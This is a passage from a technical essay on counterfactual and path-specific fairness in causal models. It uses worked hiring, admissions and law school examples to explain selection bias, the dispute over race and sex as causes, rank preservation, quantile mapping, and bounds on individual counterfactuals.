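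A single variable can also be recanting. Suppose the employer objected to A → M → Y but accepted A → M → L → Y, on the grounds that earlier employers were entitled to hire by test score. M would then lie on both an unfair route and a fair one. The analyst would need each person's test score under both A = 0 and A = 1, but the data contain only one of them. The linear equations would still produce an answer, but only because they assume that the two scores differ by exactly 4 points for everybody.

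Drawing every arrow is impractical when there are hundreds of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore proposed a "standard fairness model" that sorts variables into four groups (protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome) and leaves the arrows within each group unspecified. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, applied it to medical records to predict heart attacks, lupus, type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia. If the records follow the model, the data identify the direct effect, the indirect effect through all the mediators together, and the part of the disparity that comes from confounders. The model would be too coarse for the hiring example, because M and L would be in the same group and the employer wants to treat them differently.

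The medical records lack many likely common causes, such as access to care and trust in doctors. Kashyap and colleagues use the number of visits per year as a stand-in and classify it as a confounder. This is practical, but a noisy stand-in removes only part of the confounding. The classification may also be wrong. They note that differences in access and trust lead to differences in how much care people use. If discrimination is one reason for the poor access, visits are partly a consequence of race, and controlling for them removes part of the effect the analyst set out to measure.

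### Selection into the data

Every premise so far could hold in the population but fail in the file, because the file covers only some people. Suppose that a test score M is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so that A has no effect on it. A college admits people from group 0 who score above 0 and people from group 1 who score above 1, and only admitted people have records. The college therefore admits 50% of group 0 and 16% of group 1.

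| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True average score | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off for admission | 0 | 1 |
| Average score in the records | 0.80 | 1.53 |

A regression of M on A in these records gives a coefficient of 0.73, so belonging to group 1 appears to raise test scores. In fact, the college held that group to a stricter standard. An analyst who treats A → M as unfair will subtract 0.73 from the test score of every person in group 1 to remove the supposed benefit. If each unit of M adds b + gh = 0.65 to predicted performance, the adjustment lowers each of their predictions by 0.47 points. It therefore penalizes people who already faced discrimination at admission. More data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.73 more precise.

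Even a cut-off that is the same for everyone causes bias if the groups really differ. Suppose group 1 averages 0.40 below group 0 and the college admits everyone who scores above 0. The recorded averages are then 0.80 and 0.67, so two thirds of the gap has disappeared. The file is missing the low scorers in group 1, in whom the effect would have been most visible.

Not every coefficient suffers. In both examples selection depends only on A and M, so people with the same A and M had the same chance of entering the file. The equations for L and Y, which compare people with equal A and M, remain correct. In the hiring example, the damage depends on how the employer chose its staff:

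- If it hired by group and test score alone, only the estimate of *a* is distorted.
- If it also considered the experience rating, the coefficients in the equation for L (d and h) are distorted as well.
- If it also relied on an interview that picked up something relevant to performance but left no record, the performance equation is distorted too. The same happens if poor performers left before their first rating.

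An employer that keeps the files of rejected applicants can avoid part of this problem by fitting the equations for M and L to all applicants, because both values exist at the time of application. The performance equation still has to be fitted to people who were hired. Applicants are also a selected group, since some people never apply.

Selection can create an association between two variables even when neither affects the other. Loftus and colleagues compare two causal graphs of police searches for drugs. In one, race affects drug possession but not whom the police stop. In the other, race does not affect possession, but the police stop people partly because of race and partly because of something unrecorded, such as behaviour, that is related to possession. If officers stop members of one race on weaker suspicion, the people they stop from that race differ in behaviour, and so in drug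 possession, from the others they stop. Both graphs can produce the same police records, so deciding between them requires outside knowledge of how the police choose whom to stop, or an experiment that changes how they choose.

### Ignorability and its failure in selected data

Fawkes and colleagues used the problem of selection to criticise causal fairness methods in general. Most of these methods assume that the noise terms are independent and that the protected attribute A shares no cause with any other variable in the model. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that the record a person would have if A were set to a given value is independent of the person's actual A. Normally this holds only in a randomised trial, where chance determines who gets the treatment.

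In the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues used, ignorability with respect to sex means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance test and earned the same range of grades as the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues consider this assumption in the 1950s, when most of the men at college would probably not have been there had they been born female.

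They grant, as an approximation, that ignorability holds for birth sex in a whole country. They then prove that a model of the usual kind can have the correct counterfactuals in a selected data set only if ignorability also holds among the people selected. Write S = 1 if a person is in the data, and S(a′) for whether the person would be in the data if A were a′. For every record x that occurs in group a, the condition is

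P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

A person's chance of being selected, divided by the average chance in their group, must be the same in both worlds. The college example violates this condition because a person from group 0 with a score of 0.5 has a 100% chance of getting in, twice the group's average, but would have no chance as a member of group 1.

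The paper lists three ways to defend the usual models. The data could cover everyone, as in a census. Selection could be unrelated to the recorded variables, as in a random sample. Or the influences on selection could happen to balance exactly enough for the condition to hold, which is hard to argue for in practice. Data on law school applicants fit neither of the first two cases.

The condition also yields a test. Since no probability exceeds 1, the equation implies that nobody's chance of selection can exceed their group's selection rate divided by the other group's. In the college example, this limit is 0.16/0.50 = 0.32 for group 1, but anyone in that group with a score of 1.5 is certain to be admitted, so the condition fails. To apply the test, the analyst needs to know something about the selection rule and each group's share of the population, but not the causal graph.

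Fawkes and colleagues applied the test to Adult, a standard data set of 48,842 people drawn from the 1994 US census. For women the limit is about 0.48. But the data set includes everyone in the census who met certain criteria, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met them was included with probability 1, which exceeds the limit. Therefore no model with independent noise and an unconfounded sex variable can have the correct counterfactuals for these data. Chiappa, and earlier Razieh Nabi and Shpitser, tried their methods on Adult. The theorems that identify path-specific effects don't cover those experiments, so nothing guarantees the estimates, though they may still be close. A data set that passes the test may also lack this guarantee, because selection can violate the condition without exceeding the limit.

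The error matters for fairness because it can underrate people who overcame a disadvantage. Fawkes and colleagues describe applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still apply to law school are probably exceptional, and would have stood out even more without the disability. The usual model compares them only with other disabled applicants, who were selected just as severely, so it can treat an exceptional person as average. In the college example, someone in group 1 with a score of 1.53 is better than about 94% of the population, but has a residual of zero in the fitted model and gets a "fair" score of 0.80.

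### What a coefficient on race or sex means

All of these premises assume that A can be a cause. Many statisticians have doubted this. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can manipulate a person's race or sex the way a doctor assigns a drug. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a defence of causes that nobody can manipulate, objects that in some communities the slogan became a ban on calling sex or race a cause.

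Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They read an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible, although nobody could carry out all of them together. In the hiring example, setting A to 0 might stand for a different school, different expectations from teachers and a different name on the application. They also argue that claims of unfairness depend on such causal chains, because if race affected nothing, it could not be the reason for anyone's rejection. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended a similar position in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. On this view, a causal claim can be meaningful even if practical limits prevent researchers from performing the intervention.

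*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the dispute over whether race can be a cause "something of a storm in a teacup", at least for epidemiologists. On this account, it would be strange to say that race cannot be a cause at all, but quantifying its effect requires care. An example is the claim that a group of white patients would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. A fairness adjustment relies on the same kind of claim when it is based on an estimate that group membership lowered an applicant's test score by 4 points.

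Such numbers are easier to interpret when they come from experiments that vary only the race stated on a job application. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that researchers have described these experiments as well-defined interventions, along with similar ones in which clinicians diagnose fictitious patients. In the hiring example, the job application experiments could help estimate *t* but not *a*.

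*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories violate this assumption. For example, an analyst could draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the Pope's infallibility. Modularity would then imply that if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. But these practices partly constitute Catholicism, as hydrogen atoms partly constitute a water molecule, so there is no cause that precedes an effect.

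Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex. The usual graph of the Berkeley admissions case has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as though sex were a trait that exists apart from social patterns such as the association of mathematics with men. In their view, such patterns are part of what sex means in society and are the reason sex discrimination is a moral problem. They accept that a Catholic can skip Mass and a woman can study mathematics, but they argue that this individual variation does not separate the two concepts at the level of society, which is the level at which a causal graph is meant to hold in general.

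Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how counterfactuals work. To judge whether a loan applicant called Nora would have been accepted if she had not been Latina, an analyst has to decide which facts about her stay fixed while her ethnicity changes. If ethnicity is closely tied to family, neighbourhood and the way other people treat her, it is unclear what remains of Nora after the change. They want analysts to state which theory of race or gender their model relies on, but they do not reject counterfactuals in general.

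Judea Pearl has answered similar doubts about modularity by saying that a model can posit an intervention that nobody can carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this misses the problem. In their example, a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, so we learn little about water from its behaviour. The objection seems strongest against dividing an effect into routes, because that depends on treating A, M and L as separate things. It has less force against the observation that supervisors give lower ratings to members with the same record. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend it even to most interpretations of experiments with names on applications, since the names matter only because of everything employers associate with them.

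### Which variables to control for

The dispute matters in practice because the positions differ on which variables, such as family income at birth, belong in the regression.

For an analyst who regards race as a cause, the choice of control variables depends on timing. Variables that come before race and affect both it and the outcome need controlling. Variables that come after race are mediators, and controlling for them removes part of its effect. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* applies this to socioeconomic position, which at birth may confound the effect of race because of earlier social and historical processes, but in adulthood is largely a result of how society has treated the person. The article also cites Jay Kaufman and Richard Cooper for the stricter view that a person's race is fixed before any measured social status, so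 adjusting for status at all risks removing the effect of race. An analyst would therefore control for family income at birth under the first view but not under the stricter one.

A constructivist would ask whether low family income is part of what belonging to the group means in that society. If it is, comparing members and non-members with equally rich parents doesn't isolate race, because race means something unusual for the people being compared. Fawkes and colleagues note that the usual models lack support on either view. If race is just an inborn trait, then income and neighbourhood are correlated with it without being its effects, and ignorability fails. If race includes those circumstances, it is unclear what the counterfactual should change. Adding the parents' race as another protected attribute, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, raises the same problem one generation earlier.

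In a regression with race alone, the coefficient can mix biological differences with unequal treatment, and only the unequal treatment is a candidate for a fairness adjustment. *Context is all you need*, a paper on bias in clinical AI, contrasts an example of each. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients because of an inherited gene, and here race is only a marker of ancestry. Black patients also receive less pain relief because of what clinicians believe about them. The paper recommends replacing race with a more direct variable, such as a genetic test, where there is one.

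Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a more modest reading in 2014, which avoids treating race as a cause. They interpret a coefficient on race as the gap between groups that would remain if another variable had the same distribution in both. In the hiring example, members average 43.6 in performance and non-members 48.5, a gap of 4.9. If better schooling raised members' test scores to the level of non-members', the gap would shrink to 2.3. Equalising experience as well would leave a gap of 2, which is t. These interventions change test scores and experience, which people can change in practice. If the analyst also controls for family income, the coefficient is the gap that would remain if family incomes were equal too.

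This reading needs fewer premises. A hidden common cause of A and M no longer matters, because *a* only describes the difference between the groups. The effects of M and L on performance must still be causal, so hidden common causes of the mediators and the outcome can still bias the estimates, as can selection. An employer can use this reading to estimate how much of the gap better schools would close. It gives less support to an individual adjustment, because it does not imply that group membership lowered a particular applicant's test score by 4 points. It also does not explain the last 2 points of the gap. They could come from the supervisors' markdown or from something the file does not record, but setting A to 0 in the performance equation treats them all as unfair.

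## What individual counterfactuals require beyond coefficients

Even if every premise about causes and selection holds, and the employer has enough data to get every coefficient in the hiring model exactly right, the coefficients still do not determine an individual applicant's adjusted score. They describe how averages change, but the adjustment also depends on what that applicant's noise would have been in the other group.

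Suppose test scores are normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 0, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 1. Nothing confounds group membership, so people from group 0 would have had group 1's distribution of scores if they had belonged to group 1. One member of group 0 scored 45, which is better than 84% of that group. Three rules for finding the score this person would have had in group 1 all give an average effect of 10 points.

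| Rule | Score in group 1 | Standard deviation the rule implies for group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference in means | 45 + 10 = 55 | 5 |
| Keep the person's rank (ahead of 84%) | 60 | 10 |
| Reverse the ranks (ahead of 16%) | 40 | 10 |

The data are evidence against 55. If everyone gained exactly 10 points, scores would be equally spread out in both groups, but they are twice as spread out in group 1. The other two rules reproduce group 1's distribution exactly, so we cannot distinguish between them with any data, even from a randomised experiment.

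The hiring model has the same gap. Suppose that e_M is normal with mean zero, and replace the equation for the test score with

M = 50 − 4A + (1 − 2A)e_M

Non-members still score 50 + e_M, while members now score 46 − e_M. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, members' scores have the same distribution as before, and every regression gives the same coefficients. But the applicant with a test score of 48 and an experience rating of 44 now has e_M = −2, and would also have scored 48 as a non-member, so the test score needs no correction. The adjusted score is 47.2 instead of 49.8. The average adjustment for members is still 4.6 points.

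### Additive noise and rank preservation

The original hiring equations give a single answer because they assume additive noise. A variable V has additive noise if

V = f(causes of V) + e

where e is independent of the causes and stays the same for a person when A changes. The function f may be curved or contain interactions. Changing A then moves V by the same amount for everyone whose other causes are equal. Part of this assumption is testable, since independent noise must have the same distribution in both groups. The unequal standard deviations above show that it does not.

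Rank preservation is a weaker assumption. Write

V = g(causes of V, U)

where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the causes, and g increases with U. U is the person's rank among people with the same causes, so U = 0.84 means being ahead of 84% of them. Any continuous variable can take this form. The assumption is that a person's U would stay the same if A changed. If F₀(v) is the share of group 0 with values of at most v, and F₁ is the same function for group 1, a person from group 0 with value v would have had the value F₁⁻¹(F₀(v)) in group 1. Additive noise implies rank preservation, because adding the same amount to everyone leaves their order unchanged. The reverse does not hold, as the 60 in the table shows.

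### When mean-shifting and quantile-mapping are fair

*On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) works out what two common corrections require. In its model, the recorded variables are X = f(A, U), and the noise terms for A, X and the decision are independent. Each correction replaces X with a processed value, and the predictor uses only that value.

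- Mean-shifting computes the value a person would have in each group by adding the difference in means. It then averages these values, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.
- Quantile-mapping does the same with the value at the person's rank in each group.

Chen and colleagues state two conditions on f. The strong condition requires that the derivative of f with respect to the noise U not depend on A, so a unit of noise changes X equally in every group. The weak condition requires only that the derivative have the same sign in every group. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is trained on mean-shifted data and the strong condition holds, or if it is trained on quantile-mapped data and the weak condition holds.

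Suppose an analyst fixes a person's noise at u and imposes group a. Under the strong condition, f(a, u) is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on u. Subtracting the group mean removes the part that depends on a, so the processed value is the same whichever group the analyst imposes. Under the weak condition, the person's rank in the group depends only on the rank of u, which is also the same in every group.

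In the two-group example, one unit of noise changes the score by 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, so the strong condition fails. The processed values below are for the person who scored 45, assuming the groups are the same size.

| Record | Mean-shifted | Quantile-mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: group 0, score 45 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Counterfactual if ranks stay the same: group 1, score 60 | 55 | 52.5 |
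| Counterfactual if ranks reverse: group 1, score 40 | 35 | 37.5 |

If individuals keep the same rank in the actual and counterfactual worlds, quantile-mapping gives each person the same adjusted score in both, but mean-shifting does not. If ranks reverse, the weak condition also fails, and neither correction is fair.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that bases loan decisions on race and annual income. Income is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normal, and both its level and its spread depend on race. More noise always means more income, so the weak condition holds. The strong condition fails even if log incomes have the same spread in both groups. With the values in their simulation, the advantaged group would then earn about 1.65 times as much at every rank, so the gap in money would be larger for the rich than for the poor. An analyst could fix this equal-spread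 case by working with log income, because the noise is additive in log income but not in income itself.

In the simulation, an earlier method based on mean-shifting remained unfair, while quantile-mapping reduced measured unfairness to zero. The unfairness measure also used quantile-mapping to compute the counterfactuals. This is valid for the simulated incomes because they were constructed to preserve rank, but on real data, zero measured unfairness would show only that the method is consistent with its assumption that rank is preserved.

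Even the weak condition can fail in ordinary data. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 1 and boys' advantages bring many of them to that maximum. More ability can't raise these boys' scores, although it would still raise a girl's. None of the methods in the comparison achieved fairness in this case. Mean-shifting can also produce impossible scores. If boys average 0.5 more than girls, a girl who scored 0.98 gets a counterfactual score of 1.48.

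Chen and colleagues note that an analyst can satisfy the weak condition for most types of variable by redefining the noise. For a continuous variable, the analyst defines the noise as the person's rank within the group. This makes the method widely usable, but it amounts to choosing a rank-preserving model. If ranks really reverse, the chosen model still fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong counterfactual for every person far from the average. The paper's statistical test of whether existing decisions are fair relies on the same conditions.

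### Adapting a record in causal order

Quantile-mapping one variable at a time cannot separate fair routes from unfair ones. In the hiring example, it would remove the whole three-point gap in experience, including the point that the employer accepts. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, instead go through the variables in causal order. They use the example of a lender who predicts repayment from education and salary, when gender affects both and education also affects salary. For a woman, the procedure is:

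1. Find her rank in education among women, and give her the education of a man with the same rank among men. A woman ahead of 60% of women gets the level that is ahead of 60% of men.
2. Find her rank in salary among women with her actual education. Give her the salary at that rank among men with the education from step 1.

When the noise is normal with equal spread, this procedure gives the same result as the residual method from the hiring example, so a member's test score of 48 again becomes 52. It also works when the spreads differ or the effect of education on salary is curved, without an equation for each curve, as long as ranks stay the same.

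The analyst can also declare a variable "resolving", meaning that A's effect on it is acceptable, and the procedure then leaves that variable at its recorded value. This is coarser than judging each arrow separately. If the employer declared experience resolving, the applicant's L would stay at 44 instead of rising to 46, and the adjusted score would be 49.2 instead of 49.8.

Resolving variables create another difficulty in training. Suppose the employer corrects the test scores in its files but not the performance ratings. The ratings still contain the effects of A, and experience still differs between the groups, so a regression without A attributes some of the effect of group membership to experience. Plečko and Meinshausen show that this can happen even when the resolving variable has no effect on the outcome. To fix this, they adapt the outcomes in the training data as well.

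Ranks are ambiguous when many people share the same value. Suppose that 60% of members and 45% of non-members fail a pass-or-fail test. A quarter of the members who failed would then have passed as non-members, but their records don't show which ones. The procedure changes each failed member's result to a pass with probability 0.25, so two members with identical records can get different corrected records.

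### Reasons for an assumption that no data can test

Plečko and Meinshausen accept that rank preservation cannot be tested, "not even in principle", but they give three reasons for assuming it. First, it changes people's values as little as possible overall. In the two-group example, the average squared change is 125 if ranks stay the same and 325 if they reverse. Second, if the difference between the two groups shrank to nothing, rank preservation would imply that changing groups leaves everyone's score the same, whereas reversal would imply that it turns the best scorers into the worst. Third, they argue that the noise often stands for genes, parenting and other factors that would have stayed the same if a person's group had been different.

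These arguments make a reversal of ranks seem unlikely, but they do not establish that ranks stay exactly the same. Suppose members mostly attend schools that reward diligence, while non-members attend schools that reward quick thinking. A diligent but slow member could rank near the top among members but, as a non-member, only in the middle. Assuming the smallest possible change is a reasonable convention when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence about what would have happened to that person.

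Even if the assumption about ranks is wrong, the corrected records have the same distribution in both groups, provided that A has no causes in the graph and no variable is resolving. Any predictor that uses only these records therefore satisfies demographic parity. Only the guarantee for individuals depends on the assumption, and Silva showed that demographic parity does not imply that guarantee.

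Kusner and colleagues argue that structural equations are unfalsifiable even if researchers can experiment on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same observable distributions. They propose treating whatever remains after testing as a conjecture based on the best available knowledge, and revising it when new evidence contradicts it. New data might, for instance, include a previously hidden variable. If a measured trait that does not depend on group membership turned out to raise test scores strongly in both groups, complete reversal would be impossible.

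They also argue that avoiding counterfactuals does not avoid the problem. Someone who relies on an average effect might add that it hides no large, offsetting gains and losses, but this is "just a counterfactual claim in disguise". That is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it does not make the assumption better supported. An applicant who loses a job over 2.6 points could fairly ask why the employer chose one conjecture over another that fits the data equally well.

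An analyst can also assume less. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues tried a model in which a hidden trait, knowledge, affects grades and test scores without fully determining them. The analyst then infers a probability distribution for each student's knowledge instead of an exact residual. The typical prediction error was 0.929 with this model and 0.918 with the additive noise model. The analyst still has to specify how knowledge affects grades and test scores.

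### Bounds on the counterfactual

An analyst can report the range of answers that fit the data instead of choosing one set of equations. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) do this for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. They prove that the data fail to determine the counterfactual chance of a positive decision exactly when the profile (the recorded values that describe a person) includes a variable that A affects and that in turn affects the decision. In the hiring example, this applies to any profile with a test score or an experience rating.

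The analyst does not know what the person's mediators would have been in the other group, but does know the chance of a positive decision there for each combination of mediator values. Substituting the most favourable combination for the unknown values gives the upper bound, and substituting the least favourable gives the lower bound. Wu, Zhang and Wu tested this on 100,000 simulated records with binary variables, for which they could compute the true effect of moving a person to the advantaged group.

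| Profile | Bounds on the change in probability | Width | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.294 | 0.467 |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | 0.229 | −0.038 |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.229 | 0.145 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the bounds prove unfairness for three profiles and are inconclusive for the fourth. They are too wide to determine how much to correct an individual's score. Chen and colleagues consider such bounds often too wide even for comparing methods. If predicted probabilities range from 0 to 1 in every group, the bounds on the change are always −1 and 1.

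Wu, Zhang and Wu also alter a classifier's decisions until the bounds lie within the tolerance. On the Adult census data, this reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression from 77.2% to 69.5%, and the bounds for the profiles they list were at most about 0.07 wide. Bounds this narrow are possible only if the chance of a positive decision hardly varies with the mediators, which for the employer would mean largely ignoring test scores. The additive-noise method kept more accuracy (73.9%) but failed the fairness criterion. It also failed the criterion on the simulated data, where an additive model fits the binary variables badly. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the bounds to effects along chosen routes by solving a constrained optimisation problem.

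*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, the COMPAS study that divides defendants at age 30, allows hidden common causes and does not assume linear equations. It represents each hidden cause as a variable with a limited number of states. For four binary recorded variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough to reproduce any possible data and any value of the fairness measure. The algorithm repeatedly draws hidden causes and equations that fit the data, computes the counterfactual from each draw, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For women, it gave these intervals for how much the probability of a high risk score would change if they were men.

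| Woman's record | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior offences | 0.079 to 0.474 | 0.394 |
| Felony, at most two prior offences | −0.063 to 0.310 | 0.372 |
| Misdemeanour, more than two prior offences | −0.356 to 0.066 | 0.421 |
| Felony, more than two prior offences | −0.408 to −0.020 | 0.388 |

Two of the four intervals include zero, one is entirely positive, and one is entirely negative. Unlike the bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu, these intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of the draws. How often extreme draws occur depends partly on the analyst's choice of prior probabilities.

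The study's much narrower interval for race, from 0.235 to 0.277, is for a different quantity, the "spurious" effect, which is the part of a gap that comes from common causes. The causal graph had no path from race to the risk score, so the counterfactual effect of race was zero by assumption. The spurious effect was therefore the whole observed gap of 0.254, which can be estimated directly from the data.

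Bounds can also be estimated for the share of people an intervention harms, meaning those whose outcome it makes worse. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies this share and divides the harm into direct and indirect forms. Even a randomised trial does not determine the share, because it depends on each person's outcomes both with and without the intervention. Let F₁(t) be the share of outcomes at or below a threshold t with the intervention, and F₀(t) the share without it. If F₁(t) exceeds F₀(t) by 30 percentage points, at least 30% of people must have dropped from above t to at or below it. The largest such excess over all thresholds is the lower bound. The largest excess in the other direction is a minimum for the share who gained, and subtracting it from 1 gives the upper bound.

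In the two-group example, this method puts the share of group 0 that would have scored lower in group 1 between 0.6% and 46%, although the average gain is 10 points. The share is 2% if ranks stay the same and 25% if they reverse.

Yan and colleagues narrow the bounds by computing them separately for people with different background characteristics and then averaging. They tried this on simulated data and on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to poor families. The outcome there was adults' mental health, and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty.

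| Form of harm | True share in simulation | Best possible bounds in simulation | Estimated bounds for vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.410 | 0.220 to 0.450 | 0.319 to 0.459 |
| Indirect | 0.223 | 0.177 to 0.797 | 0.042 to 0.935 |
| Total | 0.220 | 0.082 to 0.333 | 0.337 to 0.482 |

The voucher bounds are 0.14 wide for direct harm and 0.89 wide for indirect harm through neighbourhood poverty, so the data barely constrain the indirect harm. The bounds on total harm suggest that the offer worsened the mental health of at least a third of the adults, even though earlier research found an average benefit. That lower bound depends heavily on the estimation method, since a simpler estimator gave bounds of 0.133 to 0.639 from the same data.

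### Assuming a correlation between the two worlds

Between an exact assumption about ranks and wide bounds, an analyst can assume how strongly a person's two potential outcomes are correlated. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, writes this correlation, among people with the same background characteristics, as ρ. If both outcomes are normal, the best guess for someone observed in group 0 with value y is

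μ₁ + ρ(σ₁/σ₀)(y − μ₀)

where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation. For the person who scored 45, this is 50 + 10ρ. It gives 60 when ρ = 1 and 40 when ρ = −1. When ρ = 0.5 it gives 55, the same as mean-shifting, but now as the centre of a distribution with a standard deviation of 8.7.

Bodik proves that models with different values of ρ can produce the same observable data but different counterfactuals. Common methods therefore assume a value implicitly. Predicting the missing outcome from background characteristics alone assumes ρ = 0, and adding an average effect to the person's own outcome, as the hiring equations do, assumes ρ = 1. With all coefficients unchanged, other values of ρ for the test score would give these results for the applicant with scores of 48 and 44.

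| ρ | Corrected test score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 49.15 |
| 0 | 50 | 48.5 |
| −1 | 48 | 47.2 |

In Bodik's simulations, the error in predicted counterfactuals grew as the assumed ρ moved away from the true one. More data removed the error only when the assumed value was close to the truth. A rough value can still be useful. In simulations with 1,000 people, one background variable and a true ρ of 0.75, the average squared error was 0.99 with the correct value and 1.12 when the assumed value was off by a random amount of up to 0.5.

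Bodik argues that ρ is usually positive, because traits such as general health affect a person's outcome under either treatment, but rarely close to 1, because treatments affect similar people differently. Extra variables can narrow the range, and earlier work placed ρ between 0.5 and 0.7 in a data set on twins. Without such variables, Bodik recommends reporting results for a range of plausible values.

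The choice of ρ matters most for people far from their group's average. A member with a test score of 58 is 12 points above the members' average. The corrected score is 62 if ρ = 1, but only 56 if ρ = 0.5, because half of the 12-point lead is expected to disappear in the other group. The second correction would put this member 1.3 points behind a non-member with the same record. It may better predict what would have happened, but Plečko and Meinshausen find it hard to see how it could be fair for very successful people to lose their rank in the counterfactual world.

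## Methods for fitting the equations

An analyst who has chosen a causal graph and an assumption about the noise still has to estimate the numbers in the equations. The simplest methods fit straight lines. Others include hidden traits or use neural networks, and some change the fit itself to remove the unfair effect. The choice of method can change which applicant scores higher. The linear correction described earlier puts the member with a test score of 48 and an experience rating of 44 2.6 points ahead of a non-member with the same record. Another method below puts the same member 0.3 points behind that non-member, even if the method's remaining coefficients are exactly right.

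### Least squares and residuals

If the noise terms are independent, the employer can fit each equation separately by regressing M on A, L on A and M, and Y on A, M and L. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The employer then puts the estimates into the linear correction.

Kusner and colleagues instead keep only the residuals of M and L and regress Y on them. Substituting the hiring equations into one another shows what this regression finds:

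Y = 48.5 − 4.9A + 0.65e_M + 0.3e_L + e_Y

The weights on the residuals are 0.65 and 0.3. Leaving A out does not change these weights, because the residuals are uncorrelated with A. If 40% of past employees are members, the intercept is 48.5 − 0.4 × 4.9 = 46.54. The applicant's residuals are 2 and 1, so the prediction is 48.14. When all three arrows out of A count as unfair, the linear correction gives 50.1. The residual-only score is 1.96 points lower for every applicant, so the ranking is the same.

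This predictor cannot keep the effect on experience that the employer accepts as fair, because the residuals don't contain it. But it requires less causal knowledge. Kusner and colleagues regress each mediator on the protected attributes alone, without deciding whether one mediator affects the other. In the hiring example, the residual for L is then 44 − 42 = 2 instead of 1, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.3, but the prediction is still 48.14. However, an employer who wants to separate fair routes from unfair ones needs to know about the arrow M → L.

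### Hidden traits

Kusner and colleagues sort the possible assumptions into three levels of increasing strength:

- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that do not descend from A. The analyst needs to know which variables these are and nothing more.
- Level 2 adds hidden traits that influence the recorded variables without fully determining them.
- Level 3 makes the equations deterministic, for example with additive noise, so that the record reveals each person's noise exactly. The residual-only predictor belongs here.

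"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes in its law school study that race and sex affected every grade and test score, which leaves no variables to use at level 1. At level 2, it gives the hidden trait, knowledge (K), a standard normal distribution in every group. College grades and first-year law school grades follow normal distributions whose averages depend linearly on K, race and sex. The entrance test score follows a Poisson distribution, which is used for counts, and the logarithm of its average is linear in the same three variables.

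Nobody observes K, so the analyst infers it from the record. In the hiring example, suppose e_M is 3K plus luck, which has a standard deviation of 4. The applicant scored 2 points above the members' average. Given that score, K has a mean of 3 × 2 / (9 + 16) = 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The analyst therefore expects 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 of the 2 extra points to reflect ability and the rest to be luck. Under Level 3, the analyst would have kept both points as the applicant's own.

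The law school model has no such simple formula, so Kusner and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo. This technique takes a random walk through the possible values and visits each about as often as its probability warrants. The procedure is:

1. Fit the equations, and draw many values of K for each past student from the distribution that fits the student's record.
2. Copy the student's row once for each draw, and add the drawn value to it.
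3. Train a predictor of first-year grades that uses only K and any variables that do not descend from race or sex.
4. For a new applicant, draw values of K in the same way and average the predictions.

They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

| Inputs to the predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
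| Residuals (level 3) | 0.918 |
| Knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the stronger assumptions of level 3, which let the predictor extract more information. Part of the gap may also arise because the level 2 model combines two results into one trait.

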